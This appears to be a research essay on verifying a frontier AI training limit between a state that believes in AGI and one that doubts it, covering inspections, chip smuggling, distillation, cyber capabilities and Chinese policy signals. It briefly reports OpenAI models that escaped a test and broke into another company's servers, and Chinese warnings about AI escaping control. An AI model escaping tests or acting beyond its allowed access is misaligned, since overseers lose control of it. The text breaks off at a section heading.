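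The same paper describes a burden that even an honest doubter would face. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence. Even if it opens every data centre on its list, it may still fail to show that no other site exists. A doubter has this problem when it says it has no covert project, and its reason, that it never wanted one, is even harder to check.

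These assumptions are design standards, not evidence that sceptical governments cheat. A believing state could accept all of them and still argue for sending fewer inspectors to a partner that seems uninterested. Harack and colleagues allow for that, since many of their tools can run at higher or lower intensity. But much of the equipment takes years to research and install, so a believing state that skipped it could not add it quickly if it later had doubts about its partner. The threat models therefore make a clearer case for building strong checks than for using them at full strength from the first day.

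A believing state does not know what checks would give it a 17% or 64% chance of catching its partner, which is another reason to leave a margin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, relies on a single analysis for its estimate that outsiders could detect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty's limit outside monitored facilities is 16 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times smaller. The survey lists deliberate concealment among the subjects that need more study, and it does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

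### What accepting inspectors would reveal

A defender of light checks has a good reply. If words prove nothing, the believing state can offer an agreement with thorough inspections and see whether its partner accepts. Suppose the agreement brings the partner 15, through trade or its rival's restraint, and inspectors expose secrets worth 5. A doubter gains 10 by signing. A state that values its frontier work at 90 would have to give that work up, for a net loss of 80. Only the doubter signs, so signing is evidence that a state's doubt is real.

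The test works only if the inspections are good enough to stop the frontier work. Suppose a state values that work at 100 and the project costs 10, giving the net value of 90. If the state expects to escape detection, it can sign, collect the benefits and continue in secret. With the penalty of 40 from the earlier example, it prefers this to refusing whenever the detection probability is below about 7%. That threshold assumes that frontier work is worth just as much without an agreement. If the rival would race too without one, reducing the work's net value from 90 to 50, the threshold rises to about 36%. Both doubters and cheats would then accept checks with a 17% chance of detection, so the believing state could not use acceptance to distinguish them.

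The believing state must therefore offer heavy checks first to find out whether light ones would be enough. It could relax them once its partner had signed, but a patient cheat that foresaw this would also sign and wait for the checks to be relaxed.

A state can also accept real inspections of things it no longer needs. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, compared a Soviet Union that wanted stable deterrence with one that secretly wanted superiority. Averch assumed that the Soviet Union lagged in weapons technology and knew more about American forces than the Americans knew about Soviet ones. In that case, either kind of Soviet Union might agree to limit weapons it was about to replace. A government seeking superiority would give up little by agreeing and might lull American suspicions. Even perfect inspection of the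 limited weapons might then miss the danger posed by the next generation of weapons.

Averch said explicitly that this did not make arms control bad for the United States on balance. For a frontier limit, it means that a partner's acceptance of inspections is informative only if they cover whatever the partner would use to cheat. A government might readily open its large data centres to inspectors if it expected better algorithms to let it train on a few hundred hidden chips.

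Refusal is harder to interpret than acceptance. A doubter that would expose secrets worth 20 loses 5 by signing, so it refuses even though it has no use for frontier AI. Suppose the believing state thinks its partner has an 80% chance of being a doubter and a 20% chance of being tempted, and that half of all doubters have secrets this valuable. Under thorough inspections, 40 out of 100 such partners would refuse because of their secrets and 20 because they want frontier AI. A refusal therefore raises the chance of a tempted partner from 20% to 33%, but the partner is still twice as likely to be a doubter.

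Iraq is the standard example of a state that resisted weapons inspections for reasons other than hiding weapons. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* that Saddam Hussein would have weakened himself at home and in the Arab world by revealing that he had no weapons of mass destruction and, as he saw it, would have encouraged Iran and Israel to attack. Harack and colleagues point to another motive, his fear that inspectors would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use the information against him.

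In Jelnov and colleagues' model, a weaker country decides whether to build a bomb and whether to open its facilities to inspection. A stronger country then consults an imperfect intelligence service and decides whether to attack, without knowing how much the weaker one would lose by opening up. In some cases the weaker country builds nothing, the intelligence service correctly reports that there is no bomb, the weaker country refuses inspection anyway, and the stronger one attacks. A state that believes in AGI and treats refusal as proof of a covert AGI project could similarly sanction a state that has no such project.

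A demand for inspections can be just as ambiguous. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has described a dispute over a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons in which officials publicly complained about verification, though according to one analysis many of them opposed the idea of a ban. A doubting state may also suspect that a believer asking for very intrusive checks wants to gather intelligence or prevent an agreement.

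The believing state can learn more from a refusal if it improves the offer. If the agreement were worth 25 to its partner instead of 15, a doubter with secrets worth 20 would sign, while a state with frontier work worth 90 would still lose 70. Less intrusive inspections would have a similar effect. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre in which computers check encrypted records of AI work and reveal only whether it followed the rules. They think serious effort could make such a system workable within a few years. It would not help with a government that sees allowing inspections as a humiliation, as Jelnov and colleagues describe their most stubborn type.

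Better unilateral monitoring would help when an honest doubter cannot accept inspectors. Jelnov and colleagues found that accurate intelligence makes the stronger country more reluctant to attack, while poor intelligence makes it more aggressive. The doubter could therefore benefit if its rival can monitor it accurately from outside.

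## Reasons to break a frontier limit without believing in AGI

In the earlier example, a 17% chance of detection was enough to deter a government with a valuation of 20, but only because AGI was that government's sole reason to exceed the limit. Suppose instead that it expects forbidden models to be worth another 80 for ordinary purposes, such as breaking into foreign networks. Its valuation rises to 100, and deterring it takes a 64% chance of detection. If it then placed no value on AGI, the required chance would fall only to 58%.

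A state's incentive to break the limit therefore depends heavily on U, the value of AI beyond the limit if AGI never comes. U is the difference in value between the best AI that the limit forbids and the best it allows. The incentive also depends on how much of that difference the state could gain in secret.

### Cyber operations

Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified in April 2026 to a commission that advises the US Congress. The testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), argues that China had only limited motives to steal AI until recently, but that these were growing because the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from the public, so a government that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it. American AI companies were more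 attractive targets, too, because they held lists of thousands of newly found software flaws.

None of these motives requires a belief in AGI. Lohn thinks the two countries are in different races, with American companies trying to build AGI regardless of cost and China trying to get its cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible. Although stealing a model differs from secretly training one, a state that would steal a model for its cyber value has some reason to train one if it can bear the cost.

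Lohn described the boost to China's hacking as "more hypothetical than realized" so far, but there is now better evidence of how useful such a boost could be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

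*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If a frontier limit had stopped training after Sol, a state that secretly trained an equivalent of Astra would have gone from never breaking into this network to always doing so.

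The improvement was smaller on other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results would be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a state that trains its own model need not install safeguards. A more serious limitation is that the tests had no active defenders, and a setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. An intelligence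 service could want such a model whatever it thought of AGI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September, China's top intelligence official was among those who had voiced concern about the effect of frontier AI on cyber operations.

Many cyberattacks do not require a frontier model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because of "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. A state therefore gains little from crossing a frontier limit if it wants to rob careless companies, but it may gain a lot if it wants to get into well-defended government networks.

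### Which gains would survive secrecy

Armies also want what frontier models can do. Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which drew on more than 80 papers and patents. This shows that the researchers found frontier models useful for training other systems, but those systems may not have been at the frontier. A specialised military system might stay well below a limit on general models.

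Intelligence agencies could use AI to attack more targets at once. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models in a series of real intrusions. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. Lohn also expects there to be more worth stealing, because companies are writing down their engineers' practical knowledge in forms that AI can use. A government could spy with a forbidden model for years without announcing it, and would do better if its targets never found out.

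Commercial gains are harder to keep secret. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on customers abroad. A laboratory could not sell a forbidden model to millions of foreign customers without revealing the violation. But it could use the forbidden model to train a smaller one, then sell the smaller one as compliant.

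A covert project would bring a government little prestige, because prestige depends on other people knowing about the achievement. Graylin and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's valuation partly to its brand as a national champion, which it could hardly have earned with a model nobody knew about. A government that wants prestige might instead refuse to sign a frontier limit or leave one openly.

Suppose that only 30 of the 80 in the opening example comes from cyber and intelligence work, and the other 50 comes from sales and prestige that the state would have to give up to keep the project secret. A covert project would then be worth 50, including the 20 the state attaches to AGI, and deterring it would require a 44% chance of detection. That is well below 64%, but still more than twice the 17% that seemed sufficient when AGI was the only benefit counted.

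### Insurance against being wrong

A doubting state might also worry that it is wrong about AGI and that its rival is secretly building it. Suppose the state sees a 2% chance that AGI is possible soon and a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and would lose 1,000 if the rival alone succeeded. A covert project that prevented this loss would be worth 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2 as insurance, much less than the project's cost of 10. Insurance alone would justify the project only if the state put the chance of cheating above 50%.

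Inspections of the believing state can reduce the doubting state's temptation to cheat, so the believing state may have reason to offer inspections even if the doubting state never asks for them.

A state could also protect itself without training a model that exceeds the limit. It could keep its chips and engineers on permitted work, ready to change course if it caught its rival cheating. It could also secretly research better training methods, which would be more troublesome. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids such research, but the research needs far fewer chips than a large training run and would be useful if the state ever decided to race.

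### Smuggled chips and copied models

Smuggling offers a rough measure of how much Chinese buyers want advanced computing power. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The paper extrapolates from known cases by simulating two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up cloud companies abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. The number of front companies and the size of their orders are uncertain, so the paper runs the simulation with many different values for each.

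A newer estimate covers a longer period and is larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power for AI. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation, approached the question from both ends of the trade:

- Public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false reports and undetected cases, the researchers arrived at a median of about 530,000.
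- The number of sellers in China's grey market, multiplied by their likely sales, gave a median of about 700,000.

The second calculation borrows from the CNAS model, so the two organisations' estimates are not fully independent. Trade records provide a separate clue. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

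Smuggled chips are important to China even though they are a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is about 3%, which is not far from Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But together with chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, which is generally legal, smuggled chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

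Ordinary customers already want enough computing power to break a strict limit. Grey-market chip buyers can pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and one seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. If those were H100s, 200 of them could exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about two months.

Buyers of smuggled chips need not want AGI. CNAS attributed demand for the chips to their better performance, larger supply and more mature software. A company that runs a popular chatbot needs fast chips whether or not it hopes to build AGI. One $120 million order in Epoch AI's records was for a Chinese electrical appliance company. Universities on American blacklists have also obtained Nvidia chips (Yang 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

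Suppose a believing state thinks there is a 20% chance its partner secretly wants AGI. If large-scale smuggling would occur in 95% of countries that want AGI and in 90% of countries that want only ordinary AI, discovering it should raise that estimate only to 21%. The same discovery is much stronger evidence about U, because a country with no use for advanced AI would not pay double for the chips.

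Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is similarly ambiguous. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. It says they had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, and that this shortened development and reduced its cost. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 documents, describes distillation as partly a way to offset American restrictions on chips.

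A company may use distillation to save time and money, which is an ordinary business motive. Distillation also suits a company that is content to follow, since it copies abilities that someone else has already developed. But a company that was behind and desperately wanted AGI would also use it, to catch up quickly before trying to take the lead.

If the believing state complied with a frontier limit, it would have no new model beyond the limit for others to distill, and a doubter that wanted one would have to pay for the whole project. But a company could still distill some of the abilities of models from before the agreement. This would take relatively little computation of its own, so it might stay below a cap on training computation.

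### Laboratories that want more than their government

Most of the buyers and copiers in these cases are companies, so a government may sincerely accept a limit that its leading laboratories would like to break. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories tend to think of AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek is working on models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, because it considers this necessary for AGI. If the United States were the state that doubted AGI, the gap between the government and its companies could be wider, since Lohn describes American companies as racing for AGI regardless of cost.

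There is only limited evidence that companies defy their government's wishes. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips despite both American and Chinese restrictions. But selling the smuggled chips is not illegal within China, Tom's Hardware reported that some were in the network of a state-owned company, and the American agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. Beijing may have tolerated activity it could have stopped, and a foreign government would find it hard to distinguish such tolerance from a failure to notice.

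Even a determined government can struggle to control this trade. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the US export control agency had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Ownership can also be hard to trace. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, the laboratory Moonshot AI rents banned servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

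A government that doubts AGI is less tempted to cheat, but it also has less reason to enforce the limit on its laboratories, because a violation seems less dangerous. Local officials may be even less interested in enforcement. Graylin and colleagues report that China judges regional leaders partly on business growth and innovation, and that local governments want shares in AI start-ups. Such officials might prefer not to look closely at a promising local company.

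The state that believes in AGI can try to give the sceptical government the motive it lacks to police its companies by penalising it for their violations. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a laboratory will break the limit unless the government polices it properly, and the penalty for a detected violation is 40. With a 17% chance of detection, the government's expected penalty is only about 2, so it would not spend more than that on policing. With a 64% chance, the expected penalty is nearly 8. Light checks could therefore deter the government from breaking the limit itself but still give it almost no reason to control its laboratories.

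Verification therefore has to cover domestic enforcement as well as official projects. The state that believes in AGI would want to know who owns large numbers of chips, whether national inspectors can enter private data centres, and what happens to companies that break the rules. Some of CNAS's proposals for American export controls could be adapted for this, including rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets owners prove where their chips are.

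### When a high limit leaves little to want

A supporter of light checks can reply that most of these customers would never need to cross a high enough limit. An appliance company does not need the world's most capable model, and Lohn's account of China's strategy is largely about models that are good enough. If permitted AI can do nearly everything the doubting state wants, U is small again.

The incentive to cheat depends largely on how high the limit is. The draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ operations would rule out another DeepSeek-R1, while a ban at 10²⁶ would allow 25 times R1's computation. Violating the higher limit would also take a larger and more expensive project, which would be harder to hide. Suppose the higher limit raises the cost of a covert project from 10 to 20 and cuts the cyber and intelligence value of exceeding it from 30 to 5. If the state still values AGI at 20, the detection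 probability needed to deter it falls from 44% to about 8%.

The reply works best for uses where a better model elsewhere does little harm. A hospital's diagnostic system remains useful even if another country has a better one. In cyber operations, however, the attacker's model competes with the defender's, so a model slightly better than the limit allows may be very valuable. For example, Sol and Astra may both be more than good enough for most office work, but only Astra could break into Zero Energy.

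A doubting state could also want to break the limit to catch up, if it is behind when the limit takes effect. If the United States kept Astra, as the draft treaty would allow, while the limit prevented China from training an equivalent, China would have a reason to cross it to match its rival. Lohn said in April that Chinese models had tended to trail the leading American models by about half a year. AISI found that openly available models lagged the frontier in cyber abilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less since, but its comparison did not establish whether they would match the more recent jump by Mythos. A limit high enough for the lagging state to catch up would remove this motive.

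The believing state may be unwilling to leave that much room, especially if it expects training methods to keep improving. A limit high enough to satisfy a doubter's ordinary needs could permit the models the believer wants to prevent. The case for light checks therefore weakens as the believer's preferred limit drops from far above today's systems to the present frontier or below.

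## How well outsiders can tell what a state believes about AGI

In the earlier example, a believing state could do without serious monitoring only if it was at least 98% sure that its partner was a true doubter. China is a good test of whether outsiders can ever be that sure, because specialists who read the same documents disagree about what its government wants.

Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, took the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025), which describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Qian takes a middle position in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and calls Beijing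 "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it.

Export controls make a state's beliefs about AGI harder to judge. China is short of the most advanced chips, so a government there that badly wanted AGI might still spend little on it, look for cheaper methods and talk mostly about useful applications. Evidence of doubt helps an outsider only if a doubter would be more likely to produce it than this kind of constrained believer. For example, if 90% of doubters and 80% of constrained believers would publish an industrial strategy about hospitals and factories, reading one should move an outsider from 50% to only 53% confident of facing a doubter. Evidence is also worth less if the government could easily stage it, or if it comes from people who do not speak for the government.

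### Official plans

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a policy document on the "AI Plus" initiative, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It covers the use of AI in science, industry, consumption and public administration, and never mentions AGI. Chan cites the initiative as evidence that Beijing cares about adoption. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the document advances AGI anyway, because it promotes AI agents and foundation models (the large general models behind chatbots), and because the Party sees deployment and frontier research as inseparable parts of one strategy. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because almost any AI policy would fit if plans for either deployment or research count as pursuit of AGI.

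The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as Qian quotes it. This supports the Jamestown Foundation's argument, made five months earlier, that AGI was moving from local programmes into national policy. (Beijing's city government had promised in 2023 to explore new paths toward AGI.) But the plan's sentence on AGI sets no date, budget or target, and Qian points out that the executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

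Translation is also difficult because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can simply mean AI with many uses. Its first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose". Qian thinks readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but cannot now, because the Five-Year Plan lists it separately from 通用大模型, the general-purpose large models that already exist.

The Jamestown Foundation is less careful about the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. It counts a 2017 use of the term as an early sign of interest in AGI, though it also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. It also counts two contests for applications of 通用人工智能 held around the end of 2023, one in Inner Mongolia with over 120 companies and one in Anhui with over 300 teams. AGI did not exist in 2023, so the organisers probably meant general-purpose AI.

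Some recent usage is clearer. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), Fan (2026), a researcher at a centre of the industry ministry, put the letters "AGI" after the Chinese term and argued that society should want AGI only if people can trace and restrain what it does. An outsider who only counted uses of the Chinese term would see interest in AGI in years when officials may have meant something else.

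A plan is a fairly credible guide to what it includes, because ministries, provinces and companies act on it. A government is unlikely to tell all of them to invest in robots just to mislead foreigners. Omissions are much less informative, since a government would leave out a secret AGI project. A government that believes in AGI but is constrained in pursuing it would also have good reason to write something like the Five-Year Plan, which treats AGI as something to explore and factories as the immediate task.

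### Leaders and Party journals

Xi Jinping's remarks do not show whether he takes AGI seriously. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technology, and in April 2025 he urged it to get ahead and win the advantage. A leader thinking only of industrial robots could say the same. Qian adds that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the April session. Zheng thinks an AGI must be able to cope with real surroundings and other people, not just process data. The leaders have therefore heard from a scientist who takes AGI seriously, but outsiders do not know what they concluded.

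Officials have been more specific about danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework released in 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that AI would one day obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A 2025 revision added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might happen before that.

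On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article by Qing (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

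There are reasons not to read too much into the warning. As jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as "intelligence burst", the article may express only the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. The warning is also a single sentence in an essay about global governance, in which Qing complains about export controls and about small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. Qing wants international cooperation, and a danger that no country can manage alone is a convenient argument for it.

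Zhong (2026) had already used the danger to criticise the United States in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a July article on the journal's website about OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into another company's servers. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach and how little attention it gives to safety. A government could publish such arguments without expecting an intelligence explosion.

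Zhou (2026) took a very different view of AI in the same issue of *Qiushi*. *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the age of AI, the powers of the mind are more precious") argued that AI is a machine that cannot make revolutionary discoveries, and that if it had existed in Galileo's time, it would have insisted that the Sun goes round the Earth and found Galileo guilty. *人工智能技术潜力不会自动转化为生产率增长* (2026) ("AI's technical potential will not automatically become productivity growth"), which had appeared on the journal's website three days earlier, said that companies need to reorganise before AI can make them more productive.

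Even a single writer's beliefs about AI can be hard to classify. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble but also expects AI to move humanity towards the abundance that Marx associated with communism.

This evidence looks more like an unsettled debate than a coordinated display of doubt. A government that wanted foreigners to think it dismissed AGI would be unwise to let Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, publish a warning about an intelligence explosion. The article is therefore some evidence that the doubt isn't staged, and it suggests that people who can publish in Qiushi think the probability of AGI is well above zero. It doesn't show how much the government values AGI, because fear of AGI can lead a state to hold back or to race.

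China's security minister, Chen Yixin, has more immediate fears. According to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Chen listed six main risks from AI in a September essay, including a threat to the political regime. Chen also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing worries first about people using AI to tear society apart, and only then about rogue AI. A state that doubts AGI and a state that believes in it but is constrained could both sincerely hold these worries.

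### Laboratory leaders

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more freely. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), described in an interview how an AI with hands and feet could learn from the results of its own actions and keep improving. By November 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Other executives are less interested. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei has said that China focuses on practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions.

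These executives have businesses to promote. Zhang gave the interview just before Z.ai's stock market listing, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. Qian notes that Chinese companies, like American ones, talk about AGI partly to attract customers or to match official slogans. But Qian also finds that company founders, academics and scientists close to the state describe similar routes to AGI, through robots and the physical world, and marketing alone would not easily explain this agreement.

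Outsiders also can't infer much from a developer's silence about AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that it fed records of its AI agents' work back into training, and that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Qian thinks both are attempting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build better AI, which many American researchers see as the road to AGI. Neither used the term. Automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so a company that doesn't mention AGI may not be hiding anything.

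Qian concludes that outsiders should not measure China's determination by how often AGI appears in speeches and policy documents. When deciding what checks an agreement needs, a state that believes in AGI should therefore not treat a boast about AGI as proof of a national project, or be much reassured by a laboratory that talks only about customers.

Company leaders do not speak for the government, though their ideas reach it. The Five-Year Plan promotes general-purpose and industry-specific models together, much as Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, recommended in 2024. Qian also describes state-backed laboratories that interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. The government may therefore be paying for AGI research that its officials think of as industrial policy. An inspector who visited one of these laboratories would learn what it was building, but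 not whether the government meant to fund AGI research or industrial policy.

China's interest in robots makes its beliefs about AGI especially hard to verify. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring alternative routes to AGI that involve embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. A government that hoped to reach AGI this way would look a lot like one that wanted more automated factories. A government taking this route might also depend less on the huge training runs that a frontier limit restricts.

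### Money and chips

Spending should be better evidence than talk, because a government that wants something badly usually pays for it. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Four American companies planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Judging by these figures, China does not seem to be racing to AGI.

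But Chan attributes China's different approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a lack of chips and capital, and outsiders cannot separate the two by looking at spending totals. Yang Jianlei's essay in a Party journal, part of *Red Flag Manuscript*'s *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), also combines them. Yang calls AI a tool of production and dismisses the idea that it is a new form of life, which sounds like doubt about AGI. Yang also admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and hopes the shortage will push China off the Western path of piling up computing power and electricity and towards one that suits it better. A reader cannot tell whether Yang would still reject the Western path if China had the chips to follow it.

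The chip shortage may have shaped beliefs as well as behaviour. Qian suggests that researchers who cannot get enough chips have an incentive to favour theories in which AGI depends on something else, such as robots and factories, which China has in abundance. Americans, who have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, have the opposite incentive. If Qian is right, better espionage would remove only part of the uncertainty. Spies could report what Chinese leaders think of AGI today, but that opinion might depend on how many chips the leaders expect to get.

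China spends heavily on making chips at home, an effort Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like". Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon, planned for large output in 2026. Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. A state that believed in AGI but was short of chips would want this supply, but so would a state that doubted AGI and feared foreign sanctions. In 2014, before large language models existed, China had already set a goal of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

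Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models and publish detailed technical reports about them, but this is similarly ambiguous evidence of what the government believes. A government that expected the models to bring decisive power soon would be unlikely to allow this. However, Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and even a government that believes in AGI loses little by letting companies give away models that are already behind. It also gains developers around the world who build on Chinese technology.

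Unlike its statements, a government's spending on data centres is hard to exaggerate, because others can look for the buildings. Understating that spending is easier, because outsiders can only roughly estimate how many chips smugglers have already brought into China.

### What would narrow the uncertainty

The evidence makes it unlikely that the Chinese government thinks AGI is a fantasy, or that it is in an open, all-out race to build it. If it thought AGI was a fantasy, it probably would not have put it in a Five-Year Plan, and its ministries would not have backed an institute for general AI in Beijing in 2020. If it were in an all-out race, it would probably give AGI more than a clause in the plan and be reluctant to let companies give away their best models.

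This still leaves a wide range of possible valuations. In the simple example, a state with a valuation of 20 and a state with a valuation of 100 could both have written and spent roughly as China has, but deterring the second requires a chance of detection almost four times as high.

An outsider might start at even odds on whether China is a doubter or a constrained believer. On a generous assumption, China's plans, official statements, laboratories and spending are each twice as likely to come from a doubter as from a constrained believer. If these four kinds of evidence were independent, they would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94% confidence that China is a doubter, which is still short of 98%. But they are not independent, because a shortage of chips could explain the modest spending, the interest in robots and the emphasis on applications. If they amount to only two independent pieces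 of evidence, confidence falls to 80%.

More documents of the same kind would not help much. An outsider needs an observation that a doubter and a constrained believer would be unlikely to share:

| Observation | From a doubter | From a constrained believer |
|---|---|---|
| Modest spending on AI data centres | Likely | Likely |
| A costly drive to make chips at home | Likely | Likely |
| Free release of models that trail the American ones | Likely | Likely |
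| Free release of a model that leads the world | Likely | Unlikely |
| Once chips are plentiful, most go to ordinary uses rather than frontier training | Likely | Unlikely |

The last two become possible only as the constraint loosens. If a Chinese laboratory built the world's best model and the government let it publish the model as usual, that would be real evidence that the government doubts AGI. A sudden end to free releases would be weaker evidence that the government believes in AGI, since the company might want to charge for its model or the government might fear that hackers would use it.

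How a state uses new chips is more informative, because a believer that sent them to hospitals and appliance companies to look like a doubter would have fewer left for the training it secretly wanted. Suppose 90% of doubters would spread plentiful chips widely, but only 20% of constrained believers would. Seeing a state do so would raise an outsider's confidence that it is a doubter from 80% to about 95%. That is roughly the point at which light checks became the better choice in the fragile negotiation described earlier, but it would still be too low to justify them in a sturdier one.

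A frontier limit would complicate the test, because a state that complied would not be using its chips for frontier training whatever it believed. The best time to look is therefore before the limit takes effect, while each side can still use its chips as it prefers. Production figures such as Huawei's would not be enough, since the same chip can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The believing state could ask for records of how large data centres had divided their work between these two uses over the previous few years, and check a sample against electricity use and customers' accounts. Those records would be most useful for months when a data centre had spare chips.

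## What earlier arms agreements show

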